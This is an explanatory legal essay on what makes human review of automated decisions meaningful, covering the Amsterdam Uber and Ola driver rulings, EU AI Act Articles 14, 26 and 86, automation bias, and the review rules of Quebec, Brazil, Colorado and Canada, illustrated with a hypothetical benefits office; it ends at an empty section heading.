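The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases about drivers' data on 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. One of the Uber cases tested the human review behind the closure of four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. The two had to be unanimous, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, and the district court had accepted in 2021 that this review was enough.

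The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no figures for how often the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

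On paper, Uber's arrangement was better than the benefits office's because it had two reviewers instead of one, and they were supposed to look beyond the software. The court found only that Uber had failed to show what the reviewers did with the files, not that they had ignored them.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. The European regulators' test does not include a conversation, but one is useful evidence because it can give the reviewer information the software lacked. It is not very strong evidence, since an employee can hold an interview after making up their mind. The court held that Uber owed the other three drivers an explanation of the automated decision, and that trade secrecy did not justify refusing them completely. Because of the interview, the fourth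 driver did not establish the same right.

In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The other two rulings were mainly about transparency. Drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated ratings, and how Ola allocated rides and produced its "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". According to WageIndicator, the central issue in the Ola case was whether the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects on drivers. The court treated ride allocation, pricing, ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions, so the companies had to explain them. These rulings therefore offer little guidance on how much a human reviewer has to do.

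The same is true of the much larger fine of €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent ones for low ratings, and found no human intervention at all in them. The CNIL does not list the permanent fraud deactivations that the risk team handled. The French regulator had received the original complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) reports that the conduct dated from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

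### The credit cases

Two decisions from September 2025, both described by datenschutz notizen, involved companies with no human in the process. In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later, using a risk score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. It held that the score was itself an automated decision because the supplier relied on it so heavily.

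The authority treated the two companies differently because only the supplier qualified for an exception. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority prohibited it from using the complainant's data without consent to calculate scores for automated decisions. The authority accepted that the supplier's automation was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for failures of transparency.

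If a clerk at the supplier had been involved, the supplier might have been able to argue that its own rejection was not solely automated. This would have helped KSV1870 much less, because a supplier whose clerk always follows the score still relies on it just as heavily.

The Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants' questions with boilerplate. The company had a duty to explain the rejections because it had made them without human intervention, but the authority did not fine it for the lack of intervention itself.

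### Three caseworkers

No court has yet fully described what an adequate reviewer does, so the line between meaningful and token human involvement is easiest to explore through the example of a benefits office.

Suppose first that the office cuts the caseload, the caseworker reads every file, and after a year they have agreed with every proposal. This seems to satisfy California's wording, because the caseworker understands the output, analyses it with the rest of the file and could change the result. The ICO has been more suspicious, warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The better view is that agreement alone should not disqualify the review, because the software might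 have been right all year. The review should count as meaningful if the caseworker would have refused to stop the claimant's support on noticing that the earnings belonged to somebody else. Notes on individual files, recording what the caseworker checked and why they agreed, would help the office show this.

A second caseworker may reject any proposal but has to justify each rejection to a manager. Formally, this caseworker has the authority that all three tests require. But if a justification takes fifteen minutes, one rejection takes as long as six approvals, which gives a caseworker with a weekly target a reason to approve. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should not fear a penalty for overriding the system. Asking for reasons is still sensible, since caseworkers can be wrong too and the claimant may need those reasons later. If the manager simply files the reasons, the caseworker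 still decides. But if the manager can veto rejections and never sees approvals, the caseworker can only approve proposals independently, and a court should be reluctant to treat that as authority to change the decision.

The third caseworker sees only the claims that the software proposes to refuse. Claimants facing refusal therefore fare better than the rejected candidates in the ICO's recruitment case study, who got the least attention, and the review of each refusal may well be meaningful. The approvals are still solely automated decisions, because no human looks at them. The UK's general rule covers them because it applies to any legal effect, although the rule for police and other law enforcement bodies applies only to adverse ones. An approval can also harm the claimant, since the software may pay too little, or pay too much and leave the claimant facing a demand for repayment a year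 later. The office would need a legal basis and safeguards for the approvals, however carefully the caseworker reviewed the refusals.

### What a court could look at

A court can only infer from the office's records whether a caseworker thought about a file. The most obvious measures are the time spent on each case, the override rate and the information on the caseworker's screen.

Review time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. Nobody can assess a benefits claim in two seconds, and the speed of bulk approvals has become an issue in litigation against health insurers. An average of 2.4 minutes is much harder to interpret. Reviewers might have spent one minute on each of 950 simple files and nearly half an hour on each of 50 difficult ones, which would be sensible, or they might have looked at all 1,000 equally superficially. The log may also record only how long a file was open.

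The override rate depends on the software as well as the caseworker. If the software gets a share *e* of its proposals wrong, the caseworker catches a share *d* of those errors, and they never reject a correct proposal, then:

override rate = *e* × *d*

An override rate of 2 per cent means the caseworker rejects twenty of the office's 1,000 weekly proposals. The software might have made twenty errors, all of which the caseworker caught, or 200, of which the caseworker missed 180. A rate of zero could mean that the software is perfect or that the caseworker never checks its proposals. A court would need an independent estimate of the software's errors to distinguish these cases, and the office may never have made one. A high rate does not guarantee good judgement either, because overrides can also be mistakes. The rate is still worth collecting because it can prompt further inquiry. ADGM,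 a regulator in Abu Dhabi, advises organisations to track how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why, and to flag routine agreement.

What the caseworker's screen displayed is probably the best evidence for challenging an office's claim that human review was meaningful. If the screen never showed the earnings record, the time the caseworker spent on the file hardly matters. Evidence that the record was displayed proves only that the caseworker had a chance to notice the mistake.

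It is therefore easier to show with these measures that a review was empty than that it was real, so it matters who has the burden of proof. A claimant cannot see the approval log, the override figures or the caseworker's screen. If she had to prove that the caseworker rubber-stamped her file, she would nearly always lose. In Amsterdam, Uber lost on three of the four drivers because it had the records, or could have kept them, and still could not explain what its reviewers had contributed.

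## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: the duty to make oversight effective

The Amsterdam court had to work out what Uber's reviewers had contributed to decisions already made. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, while a company is still designing its software. Other articles govern whom a deployer assigns to oversight and what it tells the people affected.

### The design duty and its aim

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the article's five paragraphs as they stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a provider to design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Because the duty concerns what the software makes possible, a provider could comply fully even if the benefits office never asked anyone to look at the proposals, although the office would then be breaching Article 26.

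Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight is therefore partly a backstop. The paragraph mostly concerns two of the nine roles that a human might play in an automated decision, correcting errors and coping with breakdowns. It does not mention accountability, dignity or giving reasons.

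The aim also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that sells to benefits offices can probably foresee that some will give one caseworker 1,000 files a week. If so, it has to design the system for a caseworker who is tempted to approve files without reading them.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the software where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a reject button belongs in the software, but a limit on caseload usually has to go in the instructions because the provider does not employ the caseworker.

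Suppose the instructions say that one caseworker should review no more than 200 proposals a week, which would allow twelve minutes for each. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 26*). But Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures, and the office could argue that this covers staffing. The better reading is that the office can choose how to stay within the limit, perhaps by hiring four more caseworkers, but cannot ignore it. Even so, the Act does not expressly require the provider to suggest a number, and a company that sells software on the promise of lower staffing costs has little reason to suggest a small one.

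### Five abilities for the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows what each ability might require in the benefits office.

| Ability | On the caseworker's screen | In the office's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning that the software matches people by surname and date of birth and can confuse them; this week's number of proposed stops beside the usual number | Time to look at the figures, and someone to call when they jump |
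| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | A prompt to check the earnings record before approving | Training that includes cases the software got wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The reason for the proposal, and an explanation of what "92% match" means | Guidance on when a match is too weak to act on |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reject button as easy to use as the approve button, and a way to restore a stopped payment | Authority to reject a proposal without a manager's consent, and a way to decide the claim by hand |
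| (e) Intervene in the system, or halt it in a safe state | A control that stops the whole run | A rule on who may use the control, and a plan for paying people in the meantime |

The last ability, halting the system in a safe state, is harder to provide for benefits software than for machinery. A factory robot is usually safe once it stands still. If the office's software also issues the payments, halting it could leave thousands of claimants without rent money. In a safe state, everyone's payments would more likely continue at the last approved amount until a person had reviewed the proposed changes.

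Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find that some requirements on the list are more precise than others. The stop button is concrete, while "properly understand" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They also note that the list omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the output.

This omission is serious for the claimant, whose payment stopped because the software used somebody else's earnings. A screen that showed "income over limit, 92% match" and explained the percentage would arguably satisfy ability (c), but the caseworker still could not see whose earnings they were. Article 26(4) doesn't help much either, because it requires the office to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and such data can still be wrong about one person. The claimant's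 lawyer would do better to rely on paragraph 1 and argue that nobody can effectively oversee a matching system without seeing what it matched.

Sometimes the provider does not know the system's limitations well enough to pass them on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on the legal requirements for hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the hiring software is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. Punzi and colleagues argue that this lack of transparency makes it harder for the deployer to maintain meaningful oversight. Even a well-designed interface might give its user an incorrect description of the system's weaknesses.

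### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second verifier helps depends on how independent the two are. If each missed one false match in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in twenty-five. But two people who look at the same blurred image, knowing that the software has found a match, will tend to make the same mistakes. The requirement to verify "separately" prevents them from checking the match together, but it still allows both to see the software's result first.

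The rule also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Article 26(10) still provides some protection in policing by forbidding decisions that have an adverse legal effect and are based solely on the output of a system that identifies people from recordings after the event.

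The benefits software can also misidentify people, but it uses surnames and dates of birth rather than biometric data, so paragraph 5 does not apply and one caseworker is enough to verify a match.

### Who owes what to whom

Article 14 is mostly about the product. The duties involving the office, the caseworker and the claimant are in Articles 26, 27 and 86.

| Who owes the duty | To whom, in practice | What they owe |
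|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | A system that people can effectively oversee, with oversight measures built in or identified (Article 14) |
| Deployer | Overseer | Selection for competence, training and authority, and the necessary support (Article 26(2)) |
| Deployer | Provider and regulator | Warning of risks and serious incidents (Article 26(5)) |
| Deployer | Regulator | The results of a fundamental rights impact assessment, where Article 27 requires one |
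| Deployer | Affected person | Notice that it is using the system (Article 26(11)), and an explanation on request (Article 86) |

The Act does not require the caseworker overseeing the system to read the file, reject a bad proposal or stop the run. Any such duty comes from an employment contract or other law, and the Act's fines fall on organisations rather than on their overseers. Article 26(2) mentions training and support but does not expressly give the caseworker a right to them. The caseworker could, however, report the office to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to this authority.

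This allocation separates the four conditions for anchoring accountability. Article 14 is meant to give the caseworker control and knowledge, but the provider and the office still have the duty to answer to a regulator. Article 26 partly closes the gap by making the office find out more about the system. The office must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the automatic logs under its control. It must keep those logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An office that kept them only for the minimum period might have no logs left to examine when a claimant received a repayment demand a year later.

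Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Recital 96 gives social services and housing as examples of public services, so a contractor running the benefits office would probably have to carry out this assessment too. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The office then notifies the regulator of the results, and updates the assessment if it considers any part has changed.

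This could produce useful evidence. If the office had told the regulator that each caseworker would review 200 proposals a week, it would find the actual figure of 1,000 awkward to explain. But the description of oversight that Article 27 requires may be short, and the office does not have to wait for the regulator's approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national authorities may demand more rigorous scrutiny before a public body uses a system. The duties on providers, by contrast, are fully harmonised across the EU. On this argument, a government would have more freedom to impose a caseload cap on benefits offices than on software companies.

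*Article 86* (European Commission) gives the claimant their own right to an explanation from a deployer that made a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

The words "on the basis of" help the claimant because they do not require the decision to be solely automated. The office cannot escape Article 86 by showing that the caseworker seriously considered her file. It is less clear how much she can demand. The office must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which may be less than the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the GDPR's right may limit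 Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right, so it is most useful when a human took part in the decision, because the GDPR's right is weakest in those cases.

### What "effective" could mean

The Act does not define effective oversight. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. Her chapter on Article 14 appeared in May 2026.

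The text clearly covers authority, through abilities (d) and (e), which give the caseworker ways to intervene, and comprehension, through (a) and (c). It covers the caseworker's environment in much less detail, including the 2.4 minutes per file, the weekly target and the manager who dislikes rejections. Most of this falls under the phrase "necessary support" in Article 26(2). An office could interpret support as a telephone helpline, but read together with the word "effectively" in Article 14, it should also include enough time to do the job.

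Fink also doubts that people suit every task lawmakers give them. She thinks humans are not very good at checking the accuracy of software's output, but can give affected people a hearing. Yet all five abilities in Article 14(4) concern the overseer's dealings with the system. None involves speaking to the claimant, who could have said immediately that the earnings were not hers. Article 14 would not require the interview that helped Uber defend its fourth case in Amsterdam.

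Sterz and colleagues offer a more exact definition. They start from the aim of reducing risk and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose any available course of action and carry it out;
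- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly.

A caseworker lacks causal power if their rejections go into a queue that nobody reads, epistemic access if they see only "over income limit", and self-control if they can no longer concentrate after seven hours of approving near-identical files. Another caseworker might be alert and well informed but approve everything because a bonus depends on clearing the queue. This caseworker could meet all three of Fink's markers except environment, while in the scheme of Sterz and colleagues the problem lies in the caseworker's intentions.

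Sterz and colleagues match most of Article 14(4) to their conditions for effective oversight, but find little in it that corresponds to the condition that overseers have fitting intentions. The law regulates what organisations do and barely addresses what an overseer wants. A deployer can still influence an overseer's intentions through job design. Like Baum and Laux, Sterz and colleagues warn against having one person both use the system and oversee it.

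Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If this is right, an office cannot consistently blame a caseworker for an error while saying they were too poorly informed to prevent it, or claim that its oversight was effective but nobody was responsible. However, the definition does not specify how much knowledge is "sufficient" for the caseworker. The natural test is whether the knowledge would enable them to reduce the risk, but the definition was supposed to help establish that. They say the vagueness is deliberate, since a factory and an admissions office need different kinds of oversight, but a court would still have to decide whether twelve minutes is enough.

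### Awareness of automation bias

Ability (b) is unusual for a statute because it names a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Article 14(4) does not expressly require anyone to reduce it.

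A provider might therefore decide that a warning on the login page is enough. The caseworker could click through it every morning, be aware of the danger, and still approve a file every two and a half minutes. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this minimal reading a considerable risk. They would read the ability in light of paragraph 1, so that providers have to take measures that make the bias less likely. This is persuasive, because paragraph 4 is expressly meant to implement the paragraphs before it, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does not make oversight effective. But a provider facing a fine would point out that the drafters did not write "reduce".

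Ability (b) also places the duty on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the office, as deployer, determines the caseworker's workload, training and fatigue. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that "competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) should include awareness of automation bias, which would give the deployer a matching duty.

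Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrongly approved file is seldom enough to show bias, because the caseworker may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. Psychologists usually detect bias by running experiments with many decisions, but repeating a real office's work under experimental conditions would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts who examine the working conditions, the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions.

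It may also be unclear what the unbiased answer would have been. Their example is a hiring tool whose provider treats it as a sign of unfairness if any group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer who lets the result stand might be deferring to the tool, or might have considered the numbers and reasonably judged the selection fair. The claimant's case is easier because the earnings either belonged to her or did not.

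A provider worried about ability (b) could also overcorrect, filling the screen with so many doubts about the software's reliability that caseworkers start rejecting correct proposals. This would harm the office and the claimants whose correct increases it delayed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases, instead of concentrating on automation bias.

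They also identify a way to avoid Article 14 altogether. Under Article 6(3), a provider can assess for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But because of automation bias, a flag can influence a caseworker even when it is not meant to. Once the provider classifies its system as not high-risk, ability (b) no longer applies to it.

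### Taking part and being able to intervene

Article 22 of the GDPR is mainly concerned with whether a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 is mainly concerned with whether a human could effectively intervene. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as requiring what they term constitutive involvement, and that of Article 14 as requiring corrective involvement. The two-person rule for biometric matches is an exception within Article 14, because the deployer cannot act on a match until two people have confirmed it.

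They conclude that a well-implemented switch "may" protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require. Their argument is conceptual and they present no data of their own, but the benefits office can serve as a test.

Suppose fifty of the 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong. A caseworker who acts as a gate sees all of them for 2.4 minutes each and catches a share *g* of the errors. A caseworker who acts as a switch lets most proposals take effect automatically and spends the same forty hours on 100 files, or 24 minutes each. If those 100 files contain a share *s* of all the errors, and the caseworker catches a share *d* of the errors in them, the switch works better only if:

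*s* × *d* > *g*

If hurried review of every file catches 20 per cent of the 50 errors, it stops ten. If the office instead picks 100 files at random for closer review, they will contain about five errors, so even a perfect reviewer will stop fewer. If the office has a good way of finding doubtful files, and the 100 it selects contain 30 of the errors, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of those will stop 27. Supervision therefore protects claimants better than hurried review only when the office has a good way of choosing which files to check. The choice is often made by another piece of software, which may also miss certain kinds of error.

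The two arrangements also differ in what happens if the caseworker is ill for a week. With a gate, none of the proposals take effect, so no payments stop, while with a switch they all take effect, including the fifty errors. The gate is therefore safer for a claimant who already receives support, but the switch is safer for someone waiting for a first payment, who would get nothing until the caseworker returned. An office could sensibly use a gate for stopping payments and a switch for starting them.

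The calculation leaves out one advantage of supervision. Someone who reviews a month's results can notice that most wrongful stops involve common surnames, a pattern that a person approving files one at a time might never see. The reviewer can then have the provider change the matching rule. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous involvement. It comes too late for the claimant, but it could prevent the same error for later claimants.

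Their comparison is a little unfair to Article 22 because it compares a good switch with a gate that only rubber-stamps. Regulators and courts already require more than this from a gate, as the Uber case shows. Where one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which a frontline worker handles individual decisions and someone independent reviews the overall results. This is probably the best arrangement for the benefits office, but neither article clearly requires it.

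An office also cannot use compliance with one law as a defence under the other. The EU's data protection bodies suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it would not always do so, and they have the stronger case after SCHUFA. An office could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a working stop button, yet its decisions could still depend decisively on the software. If it let 900 of its 1,000 weekly proposals take effect without anyone seeing them, those 900 would be solely automated decisions, however good the oversight of the other 100.

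### The timetable and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them a few days before that date. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal that would amend the GDPR. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it was published on 24 July with entry into force on 27 July. It left the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 alone, but changed when organisations have to comply:

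- from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits;
- from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products;
- by 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the rules began to apply.

Other systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A recital extends the exemption to new copies of the same model. A lender could therefore install an unchanged credit-scoring system in 2029 without the provider having to meet Article 14, as long as somebody had lawfully put the first copy into use before December 2027. The benefits office cannot rely on the exemption indefinitely, but it may have until 2030 to comply.

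It is unclear when people can start to demand explanations under Article 86. The article is outside the postponed part of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so an office could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet and nobody can demand an explanation. The claimant would answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III. Even if she is right, the provision on older systems limits the application of the whole Act, so on its wording the office might not owe her an explanation until 2030.

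Parliament and the Council justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, although a court can still examine whether the oversight was effective. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier wrote that the standards were still being drafted. The July 2026 regulation described them as delayed and instructed the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Punzi and colleagues find that the Act offers limited operational guidance.

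The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. It sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product safety law, but the provision on oversight guidelines contains no date. Until a standard or guidelines settle the matter, a provider designing the caseworker's screen has to decide for itself how much of the earnings record to show.

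The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26(2) still requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training. An office that gave the caseworker only the same online course as everyone else could therefore satisfy Article 4 but breach Article 26(2).

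## Other laws: human review on request, licensed decision-makers and protected overseers

Neither Article 22 nor the AI Act expressly protects a caseworker whose manager thinks they reject too many of the software's proposals. A newer EU directive protects overseers, but only in platform work. Other laws require human involvement only when the affected person asks or only for serious decisions, or require the human to belong to a licensed profession. These choices affect who must answer for stopping the claimant's housing support, and whether she, a regulator or a professional body can demand an answer.

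### Review when the affected person asks

Quebec's Law 25 amended the province's privacy statutes, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in September 2023. An organisation that bases a decision exclusively on automated processing must tell the person so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used and the main factors behind the decision. In all cases, it must give the person a chance to submit observations to a member of staff "in a position to review the decision".

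Law 25 would let the claimant tell a member of staff that the earnings were not hers, a chance that Article 14 of the AI Act does not guarantee. But the law does not expressly require the member of staff to reopen her case, or even to reply. A private company that withholds the notice or the chance to comment risks a penalty of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

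Brazil gives people a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, but not by a human. Article 20 of its General Data Protection Law, as enacted in 2018, let people ask for a natural person to review such a decision. A provisional measure deleted "by a natural person" in December 2018, before the law took effect, and Law 13,853 of 2019 confirmed the deletion. Congress tried to restore human review, which the data protection authority would regulate. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed this, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit.

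A Brazilian lender can therefore answer a complaint by running the application through a second program, which will repeat the mistake if it uses the same wrong record. The applicant can still ask for the criteria behind the decision, and if the company withholds them as a trade secret, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

Colorado defines human review in much more detail, in a law that has not yet taken effect. The state's original AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to apply from 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions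 from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the company x.AI could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new act applies whenever software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. An organisation cannot escape it just by adding a caseworker. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has thirty days to describe the software's role and explain the person's rights, which include asking for meaningful human review. The reviewer must:

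- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it.

The words "primary evidence" would help the claimant most, because they should require the reviewer to open the earnings record instead of relying on the software's summary. The UK and California definitions are less explicit about this.

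However, an organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define this phrase, so a lender could argue that an hour of a trained employee's time is too much for a small loan. The attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027.

Enforcement also looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the organisation sixty days to correct a violation, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work in the first financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

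EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the act exempts many of the organisations likely to use such software. One exclusion covers fraud-prevention technology and could arguably take a system like Michigan's MIDAS outside the act. The act also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so a state benefits office might argue that it is not a deployer, even though public benefits are on the act's list.

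The act is stronger on how companies share responsibility. If someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the software's developer and how much with its deployer. Contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other are generally void. A developer that wrote a discriminatory matching rule therefore could not use its sales contract to make the deployer bear all the liability.

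Quebec, Brazil and Colorado all leave it to the affected person to ask for a review. Suppose a share *n* of the people with wrong decisions understand that they can object, a share *a* of those people ask, and reviewers correct a share *d* of the errors they see. Then:

share of errors corrected = *n* × *a* × *d*

If the benefits office wrongly stopped fifty payments and 60 per cent of those claimants understood their rights, thirty would know they could ask for a review. If a third of them asked, and reviewers corrected 90 per cent of the errors they saw, the office would correct nine of the fifty errors. Even reviewers who corrected every error they saw would raise this only to ten. Better notices would help more, but only if they arrived in time. A claimant who gets one thirty days after her support stops may already have missed her rent.

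The number of people who ask for review may also mislead the office about its software, because few complaints can mean few errors or few people who know how to complain. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The share of mistakes could be higher, because workers who never contested a wrongful deactivation might not be among those cleared.

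### A human final decision for serious cases

Canada's federal government requires a human decision in serious cases even if nobody complains. The rule comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments. Its 2023 text, since revised, divides systems into four levels by the likely impact of their decisions.

| Impact level | Typical effects | Human involvement |
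|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Specific points for human intervention, and a human final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Same as Level III |

The claimant's case could fall under Level II or Level III. If the office restores her support after a month, the loss seems reversible and short-term, which suggests Level II. But if her landlord evicts her during that month, the effects are much harder to reverse, which suggests Level III.

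The department classifies its own system using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A high enough mitigation score takes 15 per cent off the risk score. Level III, where a human must make the final decision, starts just above 50 per cent, so a department could avoid that requirement by reducing a risk score of 58 per cent to about 49. This is reasonable if the mitigation prevents wrongful stops, but less so if it is mostly paperwork. The department must publish the results, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

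The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the Directive also covers software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision. This removes the incentive that Article 22 gives organisations to add a nominal reviewer. However, an officer who approves files without reading them might still count as the human decision-maker at Level III, because the Directive requires staff training but does not define a meaningful decision.

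The Directive is clearer about who is responsible for the system as a whole. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person named by the department's head, must see to the impact assessment, the testing, the notices and the arrangements for human intervention. A Level III system also needs approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

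It makes much more sense to hold a senior official accountable than the caseworker, because the official can usually change the software, the staffing and the caseload. The duty to test and monitor the system also makes it harder for the official to claim ignorance. If the official fails in that duty, the Treasury Board can impose consequences on the department or on individuals. But the Board belongs to the same government, and the Directive is an administrative policy rather than a statute. The Directive requires the department to tell the claimant about any existing appeal but doesn't create a new one.

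### A licensed professional as the decision-maker

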